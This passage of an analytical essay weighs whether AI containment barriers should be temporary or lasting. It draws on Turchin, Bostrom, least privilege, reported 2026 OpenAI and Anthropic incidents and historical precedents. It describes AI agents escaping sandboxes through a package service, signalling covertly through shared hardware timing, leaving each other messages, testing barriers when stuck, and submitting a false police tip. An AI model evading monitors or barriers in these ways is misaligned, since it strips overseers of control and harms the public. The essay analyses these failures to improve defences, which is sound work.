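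A system can also cause harm through its advice, without trying to escape. Turchin borrows a story from the novelist Stanisław Lem in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste to reduce human fertility over the long term and so solve ecological problems. In another of Turchin's examples, an AI sincerely advises generals that a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. In both cases, every barrier works as intended, and the harm comes from people following the advice.

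I think this is the most serious of the four arguments, because a better-engineered barrier would not resolve it. How much it matters depends on whether people can check an answer before they use it. A mathematical proof in a suitable formal language is close to ideal, since a small program can check each step regardless of who wrote it. A new drug design is much harder to check, because the drug might have an effect that takes ten years to appear. Code from a coding agent is somewhere in between, because tests can confirm that it does what the user asked but may miss a deliberate flaw.

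Restricting a system's output reduces both the risk and the benefit. OpenAI gave the model behind its mathematical manuscripts roughly 4,000 problems. If a barrier had let out only one bit per problem, showing whether a checker inside had accepted a proof, the whole project would have released about 4,000 bits, the equivalent of 500 characters of plain text. That output could carry little in the way of hidden instructions or persuasion. But mathematicians would have learned only which problems had proofs, and none of the ideas that might help them with other problems.

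Turchin suggests asking the system fewer questions. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of passing without one, while 100,000 uses have about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A developer could follow this advice with a system that it consults on a few important scientific problems, but the advice wouldn't help a company whose customers run coding agents all day.

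### Layers of defence

Since any one barrier may have a flaw, a natural response is to use several. Turchin bases his multilevel model on nuclear power plants and lists four levels of defence:

1. Design the system to be safe in the first place, for example by giving it suitable goals and making it fail harmlessly.
2. Limit its ability to improve itself, and watch for a "treacherous turn", the moment when a system that has cooperated starts working against its owners.
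3. Isolate it from the outside world.
4. Prepare ways to stop it if it escapes.

Barriers are only part of this model, much of which is alignment and monitoring, and they are not the part Turchin trusts most. He guesses that isolation might have about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and writes that anyone who needs it has most likely failed already.

Layers are attractive because their failure probabilities multiply if the layers are independent. In Turchin's example, four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000. Even with poor measures that each have a 90% chance of failing, about 30 of them would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

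Independence is a big assumption, though. If five layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. But if 5% of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, which defeat every layer at once, the chance of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The chance that all five layers fail separately is (0.1 × 0.95)<sup>5</sup>, which is less than 1 in 100,000 and barely affects the total. The defence therefore fails about 500 times as often as it would if the layers were independent.

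The table gives the chance that every layer fails, assuming that each one fails one time in ten:

| Number of layers | No common-cause failures | 1% of failures are common-cause | 5% of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 71 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 170 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

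With a 5% common-cause share, going from five layers to ten adds almost no safety. Cutting the share to 1% makes five layers about five times safer. A developer with limited money should therefore spend it on making the layers different from one another, for example by combining a physical disconnection, two-person approval for each transfer, and software from separate suppliers. Two software sandboxes that rely on the same package service, as OpenAI's did in July, may provide little more protection than one layer.

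Superintelligence makes independence harder to achieve, because the system's own ability could be a common cause of failure across the layers. Turchin attributes a version of this objection to Yudkowsky, in which a powerful enough agent will get through every stage or find a way around all of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system can defeat any layer that people build, and that otherwise each layer has about a 5.3% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each layer still fails about one time in ten overall, as before, but all five now fail together at least one time in 20. Testing the layers separately, against weaker systems, would not reveal this risk.

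Turchin accepts much of the objection. He concludes that multilevel confinement could give a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI, but may not be enough for a superintelligent one. He would use it to stop a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent. He guesses that a system equivalent to about ten people working together could be useful and controllable, while one equivalent to more than a thousand would break most of his defences. He admits that the figure of ten is intuitive, and he gives no calculation for the thousand either.

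### Eventual failure and useful delay

Turchin also writes that confinement will inevitably fail, because the probability of failure grows with time. A barrier that is certain to fail eventually may still last long enough to be valuable.

A barrier with a 1% chance of failing each month has an 11% chance of failing within a year, 45% within five years and 91% within 20 years. It would almost certainly fail eventually, but it would last a little over eight years on average, and developers could use that time to study the system, improve their alignment methods or decide to shut it down.

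A delay is much less useful if nobody notices when it ends, as with the escape at OpenAI in July. This is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater emphasize detection so heavily, and it may be why Turchin cares more about catching a system at the moment it turns against its owners than about how strong the barrier is.

A constant risk of 1% a month is also too optimistic if the system keeps learning about its enclosure or thinks much faster than its guards. At the million-fold speed that Vinge imagined, a barrier that relies on software flaws being hard to find might last only minutes. But the system's speed does not make people act faster. If staff carry one drive out of an air-gapped building each week, the system gets about 52 chances a year to send something out that way, although it can prepare each one extremely well.

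## Are barriers a stopgap or a lasting part of the design?

People disagree about how long barriers should stay in place. Some AI researchers regard them as temporary protection while they work out how to align AI systems. Many security engineers would limit what a system can access even after years of good behaviour. Others would remove some barriers as a system matures but keep the rest because of the power the system would gain without them.

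### Barriers as a way to buy time

Nick Bostrom took the stopgap view in *Superintelligence*, calling capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He argued that unless people intend to confine a superintelligent system forever, they will have to learn to give it suitable motives. Roman Yampolskiy came to a similar view from computer security. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), he proposed a strict confinement protocol but claimed only that it might delay harm while people benefited from the system.

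One reason to expect barriers to be temporary is that people build AI systems to use them. The more useful a system becomes, the more its owners lose by keeping it away from live data, customers and machinery.

Barriers also tend to weaken relative to the systems behind them. If the monthly risk of failure started at 1% and doubled every six months as better models arrived, the chance of failure would be about 60% within two years and 99% within three. At a constant monthly risk of 1%, it would be 21% within two years. If alignment researchers needed five years, a barrier with the rising risk would almost certainly fail before they finished.

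That doubling is only an assumption, because developers can use capable models to repair barriers as well as to attack them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack its own training environment that autumn, then sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several open-source isolation projects. Some of its agents had also signalled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI added monitoring for such signals. Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a developer can search for flaws before putting a new model behind the barrier.

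A bigger problem with the stopgap view is that successful alignment would remove only one of the three dangers that barriers address. A thief could still retrain a perfectly aligned model, and users or outside attackers could still misuse it. Bostrom was writing mainly about superintelligent systems with plans of their own. His argument is strong against relying on barriers alone to contain such a system permanently, but it gives little reason to remove the barriers that protect against theft and mistakes.

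A stopgap plan also requires people to recognise when barriers are no longer needed. If developers remove them because they mistakenly believe a system is aligned, they lose the protection while they still need it. A system that sought more access would have a reason to encourage that belief.

Calling barriers temporary could also affect how well developers build them. A company that expects to need strong isolation for only two years has little reason to start on the shielded buildings and new chips in the SL5 draft.

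### Access limited to the task

The main argument for lasting barriers comes from the principle of least privilege, which is older than the confinement of AI. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle's main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to trusted people and programs as much as to suspicious ones. For example, a hospital keeps its accountants out of patients' medical notes even if it trusts them.

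Under this rule, a coding agent fixing a bug in one repository gets access to that repository until it finishes. It gets no credentials for the company's other projects, however well it did on earlier jobs. Because the developer grants access one task at a time, they never have to make one large decision to trust the system.

Some people who use AI at work already think roughly this way. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and aviation, and identified four ways organisations establish trust in software that includes generative AI. One relies on containment, and the other three are operational, engineering and statistical.

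Two members of the team had earlier ranked organisations on a single five-level ladder of AI adoption. After the interviews, the team replaced the ladder with eight separate scales, including one for an agent's authority and one for how well the surrounding architecture contains it. Bosch and colleagues propose that what matters is whether the agent's authority fits the arrangements around it, so a higher position on a scale is not automatically better. Too much authority is dangerous, and too little creates needless friction. If they are right, an organisation still needs containment as it gains experience with AI.

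The study is modest evidence for that. Bosch and colleagues chose participants for variety rather than representativeness, and they leave quantitative testing of their hypothesis to later research. Most of the interviewees used AI to build ordinary software or put it into products, which is different work from training a frontier model.

Evidence of safety may always be incomplete. For example, one interviewee, a software architect who works on driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one system. An AI developer could run 100,000 copies at once and finish in about four months, but the result would apply only to that model and to conditions like those of the test.

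OpenAI accepts part of this point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The company says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

Still, least privilege doesn't set an upper limit on access. A personal assistant that answers email, books travel and pays bills needs access to the inbox, the calendar and the bank card. An agent that runs a company's computer systems needs the power to stop them. Anthropic's decision to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service could be consistent with least privilege if the work required it. A company could follow the rule at every step and still end up with AI systems that control almost everything it does.

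It is also hard to know in advance what a task requires. A programmer often discovers halfway through a job that it depends on a file nobody mentioned. If the limits are too tight, the agent gets stuck, and the OpenAI incidents suggest that stuck agents are the most likely to test their barriers. For the rule to work, agents need a quick way to ask for more access, and someone needs to review each request carefully.

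### Separate services and proved hardware

Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the design of AI itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggested that very advanced AI could be a collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded resources, rather than one agent with broad, long-term goals. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. For example, one service might write a software fix, another might check it for faults and a third might install it, so no service would need the combined access of all three.

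This arrangement helps only if the services don't cooperate against their owners. Drexler thought developers could prevent collusion by using systems that differ from one another and restricting what passes between them. Without those precautions, agents can leave each other messages, as they did in OpenAI's July tests.

Drexler's proposal also has a commercial weakness. Passing work from one narrow service to another takes time and loses context, so a customer has good reason to prefer a single agent with broad access. Claude Code, for example, reads, writes, tests and submits code in one session. Services with narrow access might be safer, but the people who benefit from that safety are often not the ones choosing the product.

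Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed barriers that might not weaken as AI improves. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they described hardware that would run a program only if the program came with a mathematical proof that it met a given specification. A small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so an untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof. If the checker and the hardware worked correctly, even a more intelligent system could not get a proof of a false claim accepted.

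Writing the specification is the difficult part. Engineers can state precisely that a program must never write outside a certain folder or send data to a server that is not on a list, but nobody knows how to state as precisely that it must never harm anyone. Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, a much larger claim than current methods can support. Their hardware looks more promising for enforcing narrow limits on access, where the rules are simple enough to prove that a program follows them.

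### Stages and powers

Many of these disagreements shrink when people consider each stage of a model's life separately instead of asking whether barriers in general should last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research stage. It emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

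Other barriers depend on what the system would gain from crossing them, whatever stage it has reached. The two most obvious cases are control of weapons and of the system's own training. Many armed forces do not let even an officer with a perfect record launch a nuclear weapon alone, because nobody can reverse the result.

With most kinds of access, an owner who makes a mistake can notice it and withdraw the access. Control of training is different because a system that could change its own training or its monitors could also change the evidence people use to decide whether it should have that power. If granting the power was a mistake, people might lose the means of finding out.

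| Barrier | What it depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Stage | End of training, or better safeguards |
| Sealed test of a model without its safeguards | Stage | End of the test |
| No credentials for other projects | Task | A task that needs them |
| No independent control of weapons | Power | No amount of good behaviour by itself |
| No control of its own training or monitors | Power | No amount of good behaviour by itself |

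This mixed position seems the most defensible of the three. It explains why a developer can reasonably give a tested agent web access while refusing to let it edit its own monitoring software. It also avoids a weakness of least privilege, because it withholds some powers even when a task appears to need them.

The categories are harder to separate in practice, though. An AI system that fixes a bug in a company's training software has influenced how the company trains its next model. If agents make thousands of such repairs, they may control much of the training without anyone having decided that they should. AI companies badly want this kind of help with research. A company could let agents propose changes and have people approve them, but people who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did.

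Stages also overlap. A company may keep training a model after customers have started using it, and its own staff may use a model for months before release. When a barrier is tied to one stage, this overlap can make it unclear when the barrier should end.

### The withdrawals of October 2026

In October 2026, two leading developers took away access they had been giving their models. The Anthropic incident that drew the most attention had happened on 18 July. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. If it had been working on a stored copy of the site, the form would have sent nothing to the police.

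Anthropic published this and other cases on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A week later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents of its own. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company labelled two of them "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Such delays weaken the case for giving models live access and relying on monitoring to catch problems.

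OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train all its frontier models offline, with a stored copy of the web. It attributed the decision to "the current state of alignment research", monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) adds that the policy will last until safeguards are good enough to justify broader access.

This appears to be a stopgap, because OpenAI refers to the current state of things and expects it to change. But its announcement gives no date and no test that the safeguards would have to pass. It is also unclear whether all three areas have to improve, or whether enough progress in one could make up for a lack of it in the others.

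The condition about internet infrastructure could keep the rule in place for a long time. OpenAI can improve its own alignment methods and monitoring, but it does not run most of the world's websites, many of which have old software and few staff. A model that can break into ordinary servers is dangerous to them even if OpenAI's own network is secure.

The standard will probably rise as well. Constantin reports that OpenAI's attacking agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but that the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. If better safeguards halve the chance that a model causes harm online, and the next model is twice as capable of causing it, the risk is unchanged. A rule that OpenAI describes as temporary could then last for many generations of models.

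The same vagueness could make the rule short-lived. The wording would let OpenAI decide within months that its safeguards are good enough, perhaps because a competitor is pulling ahead.

OpenAI paired this rule with a design principle that has no such condition. IANS quotes the company as defining "a strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use". The boundary has to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts by agents to cross it. This is close to the principle of least privilege, and better alignment would not obviously make it unnecessary. OpenAI's policy therefore fits the mixed position fairly well, because the principle that infrastructure should enforce an agent's limits could outlast the temporary ban on live internet access.

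### Why released agents stay online

The withdrawals did not apply to the agents that customers use. OpenAI had said in August that its training pause did not cover all research, training or customer-facing products. In October, it explained that research settings differ from customer settings, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training.

Developers also sometimes remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Models in development are often more capable than those sold to customers. A customer's agent usually works for somebody who chose the task and may notice a strange result, whereas a developer may launch thousands of test runs that nobody reads at the time.

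These are good reasons to treat the two settings differently, but probably not the whole explanation. Live access is much of what customers pay for, so OpenAI would have lost most of the market for agents if it had applied its rule to products.

The distinction also depends heavily on the last stages of training. OpenAI draws on the same field of alignment research for released and unreleased models, so if that research is too weak to allow live access during training, the final stages have to add a great deal of safety. The Philadelphia case gives some reason to doubt that they do, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a commercial model when it submitted the false tip. The harm was small, and one case is little evidence of how often customers' agents do such things, but it shows that release is not a reliable sign that a model will behave well on live websites.

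If a developer trains and tests a model only offline, customers may be the first people to see how it behaves on the live web. The internal stage in OpenAI's November account could reduce this risk. Before release, staff could give the finished model live access for a limited set of tasks and monitor it closely. That would be a sensible use of a barrier meant for one stage of development, since the developer would remove it in steps.

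### What barriers cost

Live internet access helps teach a model to browse, as OpenAI acknowledged when it withdrew that access. Real sites change their layout, reject passwords, ask for confirmation and sometimes go down. A model that has practised only on saved pages may handle these things badly. Developers can build imitation shops, inboxes and booking systems inside the barrier, but each takes work and contains only the difficulties its designers thought of.

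Unrealistic training can also affect safety. If a model learns to distinguish the imitation from the real web, it might follow the rules only in the imitation. Even a model that doesn't do this will meet situations online that its training did not cover, such as a form that reaches a real police force. Isolation protects the public during training, but it may make it harder for the developer to predict what the model will do afterwards.

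Barriers also slow research. OpenAI paused many research runs because of the Hugging Face incident. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. As of 18 August, a significant number involving its Astra models were still waiting. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

The company also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less for the work. The monitoring uses this computing power, not the barriers, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Staff still need some outside links to run and watch tests in OpenAI's offline environment, so it needs monitors as well as a barrier.

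A stopgap barrier is partly meant to delay work, but the work it stops may include alignment research. If it slows alignment research as much as the company's other work, it gives the company no extra time to solve alignment, which was its purpose. OpenAI responded sensibly by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

A company gives up more when it acts alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised this problem in Fortune in October 2026. OpenAI's two training pauses that summer and autumn lasted two weeks and 11 days, about 25 days in total. A developer with a three-month lead would lose more than a quarter of it in that time if its closest competitor carried on as usual. Its restraint might then do little for public safety, because the less careful company would reach the next level of capability first.

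This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for going without barriers until everyone agrees. A company that builds barriers gets some of the benefit itself, since an escape can damage its systems, as the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster did, and can lead to investigations and lost customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also made similar changes within two weeks of each other, apparently without a formal agreement. However, both had recently had embarrassing incidents, and a competitor that had not might see less reason to make such changes.

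Some barriers are also more burdensome than others. Keeping a coding agent's real credentials outside its sandbox takes some initial engineering but then barely affects its work. Keeping a model off the live web affects almost every task that would use it. A developer who wants barriers to last should expect the least burdensome ones to survive longest, regardless of their importance, and may have to protect the others with firmer rules.

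### If AI systems have interests

All these costs fall on people, but lasting barriers might also wrong the AI systems if some of them have interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any current system does. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that many safety measures, including constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration and death, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and treating those systems well.

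Applied to barriers, the argument is roughly that it is normally wrong to confine someone indefinitely for what they might do, when they have done nothing. A barrier does this to an AI system, because it confines a well-meaning system in the same way as a dangerous one. If no evidence about the system's aims could ever be enough, the system has no way to earn its release.

One reply is that AI systems have no interests, so barriers cannot wrong them. That may well be true of present systems, but it is a risky basis for a permanent policy, because a lasting barrier would also cover future systems, and developers might build some that do have interests.

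Another reply is that confinement might not be bad for an AI system even if it has interests. Prison harms people largely because they need company, movement and control over their own lives. A language model in a sandbox may have no comparable needs, and a stored copy of the web may be as good for it as the live one. But its developer has shaped its preferences. If a company trained a system to be content with confinement, that contentment would be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair.

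People also restrict others who have done nothing wrong when the danger is great enough, as in quarantine for an infectious disease. This seems a strong justification for confining a system that might cause a catastrophe. But most people accept that a quarantine should be no harsher than necessary and should end when the danger does, and the same conditions would apply to an AI system. A developer that relied on this argument would have to review its barriers regularly, and could not leave them in place just because removing them was inconvenient.

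Replacing barriers with alignment would not avoid the moral problem either. Training changes what a system wants, and Long, Sebo and Sims list alteration among their worries. A system with interests might or might not prefer confinement to having its character rewritten. Barriers can also differ greatly in how much they would harm such a system. In the Guillotine design, for example, cutting a model's power is reversible, but destroying the installation could amount to killing the system if no copy existed elsewhere.

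The objection is weakest against barriers that protect particular powers. Free adults cannot open their neighbours' bank accounts or launch their country's missiles, and few would call this imprisonment. A system with full moral standing could have no better claim to control weapons than a person has. Its claim to control its own training is harder to judge, because people have some claim over what happens to their own minds. The objection is strongest against total isolation that continues after the original reason for it has gone, so a developer who isolates a system completely should say in advance what would end the isolation.

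## What happened when other fields relaxed their containment?

AI developers have little experience deciding when to end a system's isolation, but people in other fields have faced similar decisions. Biologists loosened the rules for gene splicing in stages, and NASA stopped quarantining astronauts who came back from the Moon. A Canadian company replaced hardware protections on a radiation machine with software, and patients died. American nuclear engineers have kept the containment buildings around their reactors.

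### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. The bacterium they used most, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread disease, or carry genes from tumour viruses into people, but nobody knew how likely this was.

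In 1974, a committee of leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because they knew so little, they wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved. They advised against doing some experiments at all for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

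The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes four levels of physical containment, as Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, sets them out:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added more equipment, most importantly safety cabinets for some operations.
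- P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory, so that less could drift out.
- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, where scientists worked through glove ports, with further barriers around them.

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using organisms that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Researchers weakened K-12, a long-established laboratory strain of *E. coli*, through changes such as making it sensitive to sunlight and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Before approving a weakened strain, NIH's advisory committee wanted data on how well the strain survived.

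Berg and colleagues expected that documented improvements in these organisms could justify lighter physical containment. This is a precedent for the idea that better alignment could justify fewer barriers around an AI system. But biologists could count the surviving bacteria, and nobody has an equally direct measure of alignment.

The rules soon looked too strict. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

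Evidence was also hard to get. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that scientists had restricted as potentially hazardous the same experiments that would eventually have to provide evidence about the risk. Opponents sued to block a risk study testing whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus could infect mice. A court refused to stop it in March 1978. The results were largely reassuring, but the researchers published them in 1979, after the first major relaxation.

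That relaxation relied more on expert judgement. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH proposed new rules and held a public hearing, then mailed a second draft and its reasons to more than 2,500 people. The chief lawyer of NIH's parent department chaired another hearing. In December 1978, NIH generally lowered the containment required for experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous.

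The revision also included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, and NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The committee voted, and a federal official made the final decision. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, mostly by reducing requirements. By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers had produced millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

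Some containment remained. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still include a section on containment, and laboratories still handle the most dangerous known pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, under the strictest conditions.

The decision was only partly independent, because NIH funded much of the research it was restricting. Its advisory committee was originally made up entirely of scientists. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

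Some of the public had demanded a say much earlier. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that at a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, someone held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city council called for a six-month halt to the higher-containment research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the problem. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules, with a few added restrictions.

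Science alone probably does not explain why the rules loosened. Much remained uncertain, and the growing biotechnology industry wanted fewer restrictions. Britain's advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, before the two converged as both countries worried about falling behind competitors. The relaxation may still have been right, but the commercial pressure would have existed even if the evidence had been worse.

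### Apollo

In 1964, a conference of American scientific and government bodies concluded that life on the Moon could not be ruled out. The conference advised isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks and examining lunar samples behind "absolute biological barriers", according to the National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002). An interagency committee took charge of quarantine policy in 1966. It represented NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and three government departments, including Agriculture.

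After Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, scientists tested the lunar material on cultures and living things. They found no exotic microorganisms, although some plants exposed to the material grew better. According to NASA's history of the missions, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a committee judged the samples harmless and let NASA release them to researchers that September.

Early in 1970, when it also had results from Apollo 12, the committee recommended ending quarantine for crews. It wanted to keep testing samples and to maintain containment in the laboratory, partly because containment also protected the samples. The National Academy's Space Science Board saw no reason to drop the quarantine yet, because Apollo 11 and 12 had landed on the dark plains called maria and Apollo 13 was heading for the highlands.

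Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because that crew planned to bring back a deep core sample, which might differ from surface material. Tests again found nothing, and NASA ended crew quarantine in spring 1971, before Apollo 15.

NASA and its advisers kept asking whether the next mission would go beyond the conditions they had already tested. An AI developer could ask the same question before moving an agent from saved web pages to live ones.

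*Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that during the quarantine after Apollo 11, a torn glove exposed two technicians to lunar material, and a leak in an autoclave, a machine for sterilising equipment, exposed four more. Scientists outside the government had also doubted that NASA could keep contaminants from escaping while the capsule floated in the Pacific. The quarantine might well have failed if the Moon had harboured a dangerous microbe, and nobody came to harm because there was none.

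### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. It could treat patients with a beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the X-ray equipment in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that prevent a machine from operating unless its parts are set up safely). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from older machines.

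AECL's evidence for this design was poor. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> and gave no justification.

Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, but six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, while the machine displayed an underdose. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, another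 patient received a fatal overdose because of the same fault.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. After the accidents in Tyler, a physicist at the university found that the students' unusual ways of editing data were triggering the error, and that the machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on. The same error killed patients on the Therac-25, so comparing the two machines comes close to a controlled test of those circuits.

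The fuses also show how a barrier can hide evidence about whether it is needed. The Therac-20 seemed safe partly because its hardware made software errors harmless. Anyone deciding whether the software was safe without that hardware needed to know how often the hardware had prevented harm. Similarly, if a sandboxed agent has done no damage for a year, the agent may be safe, or the sandbox may have blocked its harmful requests. The developer needs records of what the sandbox blocked to tell the difference.

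AECL was slow to restore the protections. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the problem. It told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A physicist at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why staff had not believed the machine could have injured one of their patients.

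In 1985, Canadian regulators and a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic asked for an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL agreed only in 1987, after the sixth overdose. American and Canadian regulators then had the company advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until it was fixed. The final repairs included hardware that shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse and interlocks that prevented treatment with the turntable in the wrong position.

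In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that companies were still often replacing hardware protections with software thirty years after the accidents. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions on observations, measurements and tests that somebody can verify, and does not accept predicted probabilities of future accidents. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, but had lost none of the submarines in the programme since. The programme probably changed too many things for the rule about probabilities to deserve all the credit.

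### Nuclear reactors

A containment building is a thick steel and concrete structure around a nuclear reactor. The reactor also has a steel vessel and emergency cooling systems, so the building may go decades without having to contain an accident. American practice has been to keep the building as a last layer, even though that record could be used to argue for leaving it out of new designs.

About half of the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, according to a 2011 report by the public radio station KUNC. The largest dose any nearby resident received was less than 0.5 millisieverts, well below what people typically receive from natural sources in a year. National Geographic quotes Peter Bradford, a US nuclear regulator at the time, as saying that much of what regulators thought they knew on the third day was wrong. They did not learn for years how much fuel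 had melted, or that hydrogen had exploded inside the building on the first day. The building limited the damage even though the people in charge misunderstood what was happening inside.

Some radioactive material escaped. A pump started automatically and moved contaminated water to an auxiliary building, where radioactive gases got out through a stack. Operators had not yet closed the connection between the two buildings. As in the escapes from OpenAI's sandbox through its package service, the way out was a connection that people had built for ordinary work.

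Chernobyl had no comparable containment building. In 1986, a power surge and explosions destroyed one of its reactors, and the graphite in the core burned. Radioactive material had a direct path into the air, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Comparing Fukushima and Chernobyl*. The institute represents the American nuclear industry, which has an interest in emphasising how its reactors differ from Chernobyl's.

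The comparison supports keeping containment buildings, but it does not show how much difference they make. Chernobyl's explosions might have broken an American-style building. The buildings used at the time of Three Mile Island were not designed to contain a complete meltdown, and one could have burst within hours if emergency cooling had failed. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 had containment structures but still released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl.

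The argument for a permanent last layer of containment is strongest where an accident would be catastrophic and irreversible, and where people might misunderstand it as it happened. Giving an AI system control of its own training and monitors would meet both conditions, but giving a coding agent access to one more repository usually would not.

### Sound and unsound relaxation

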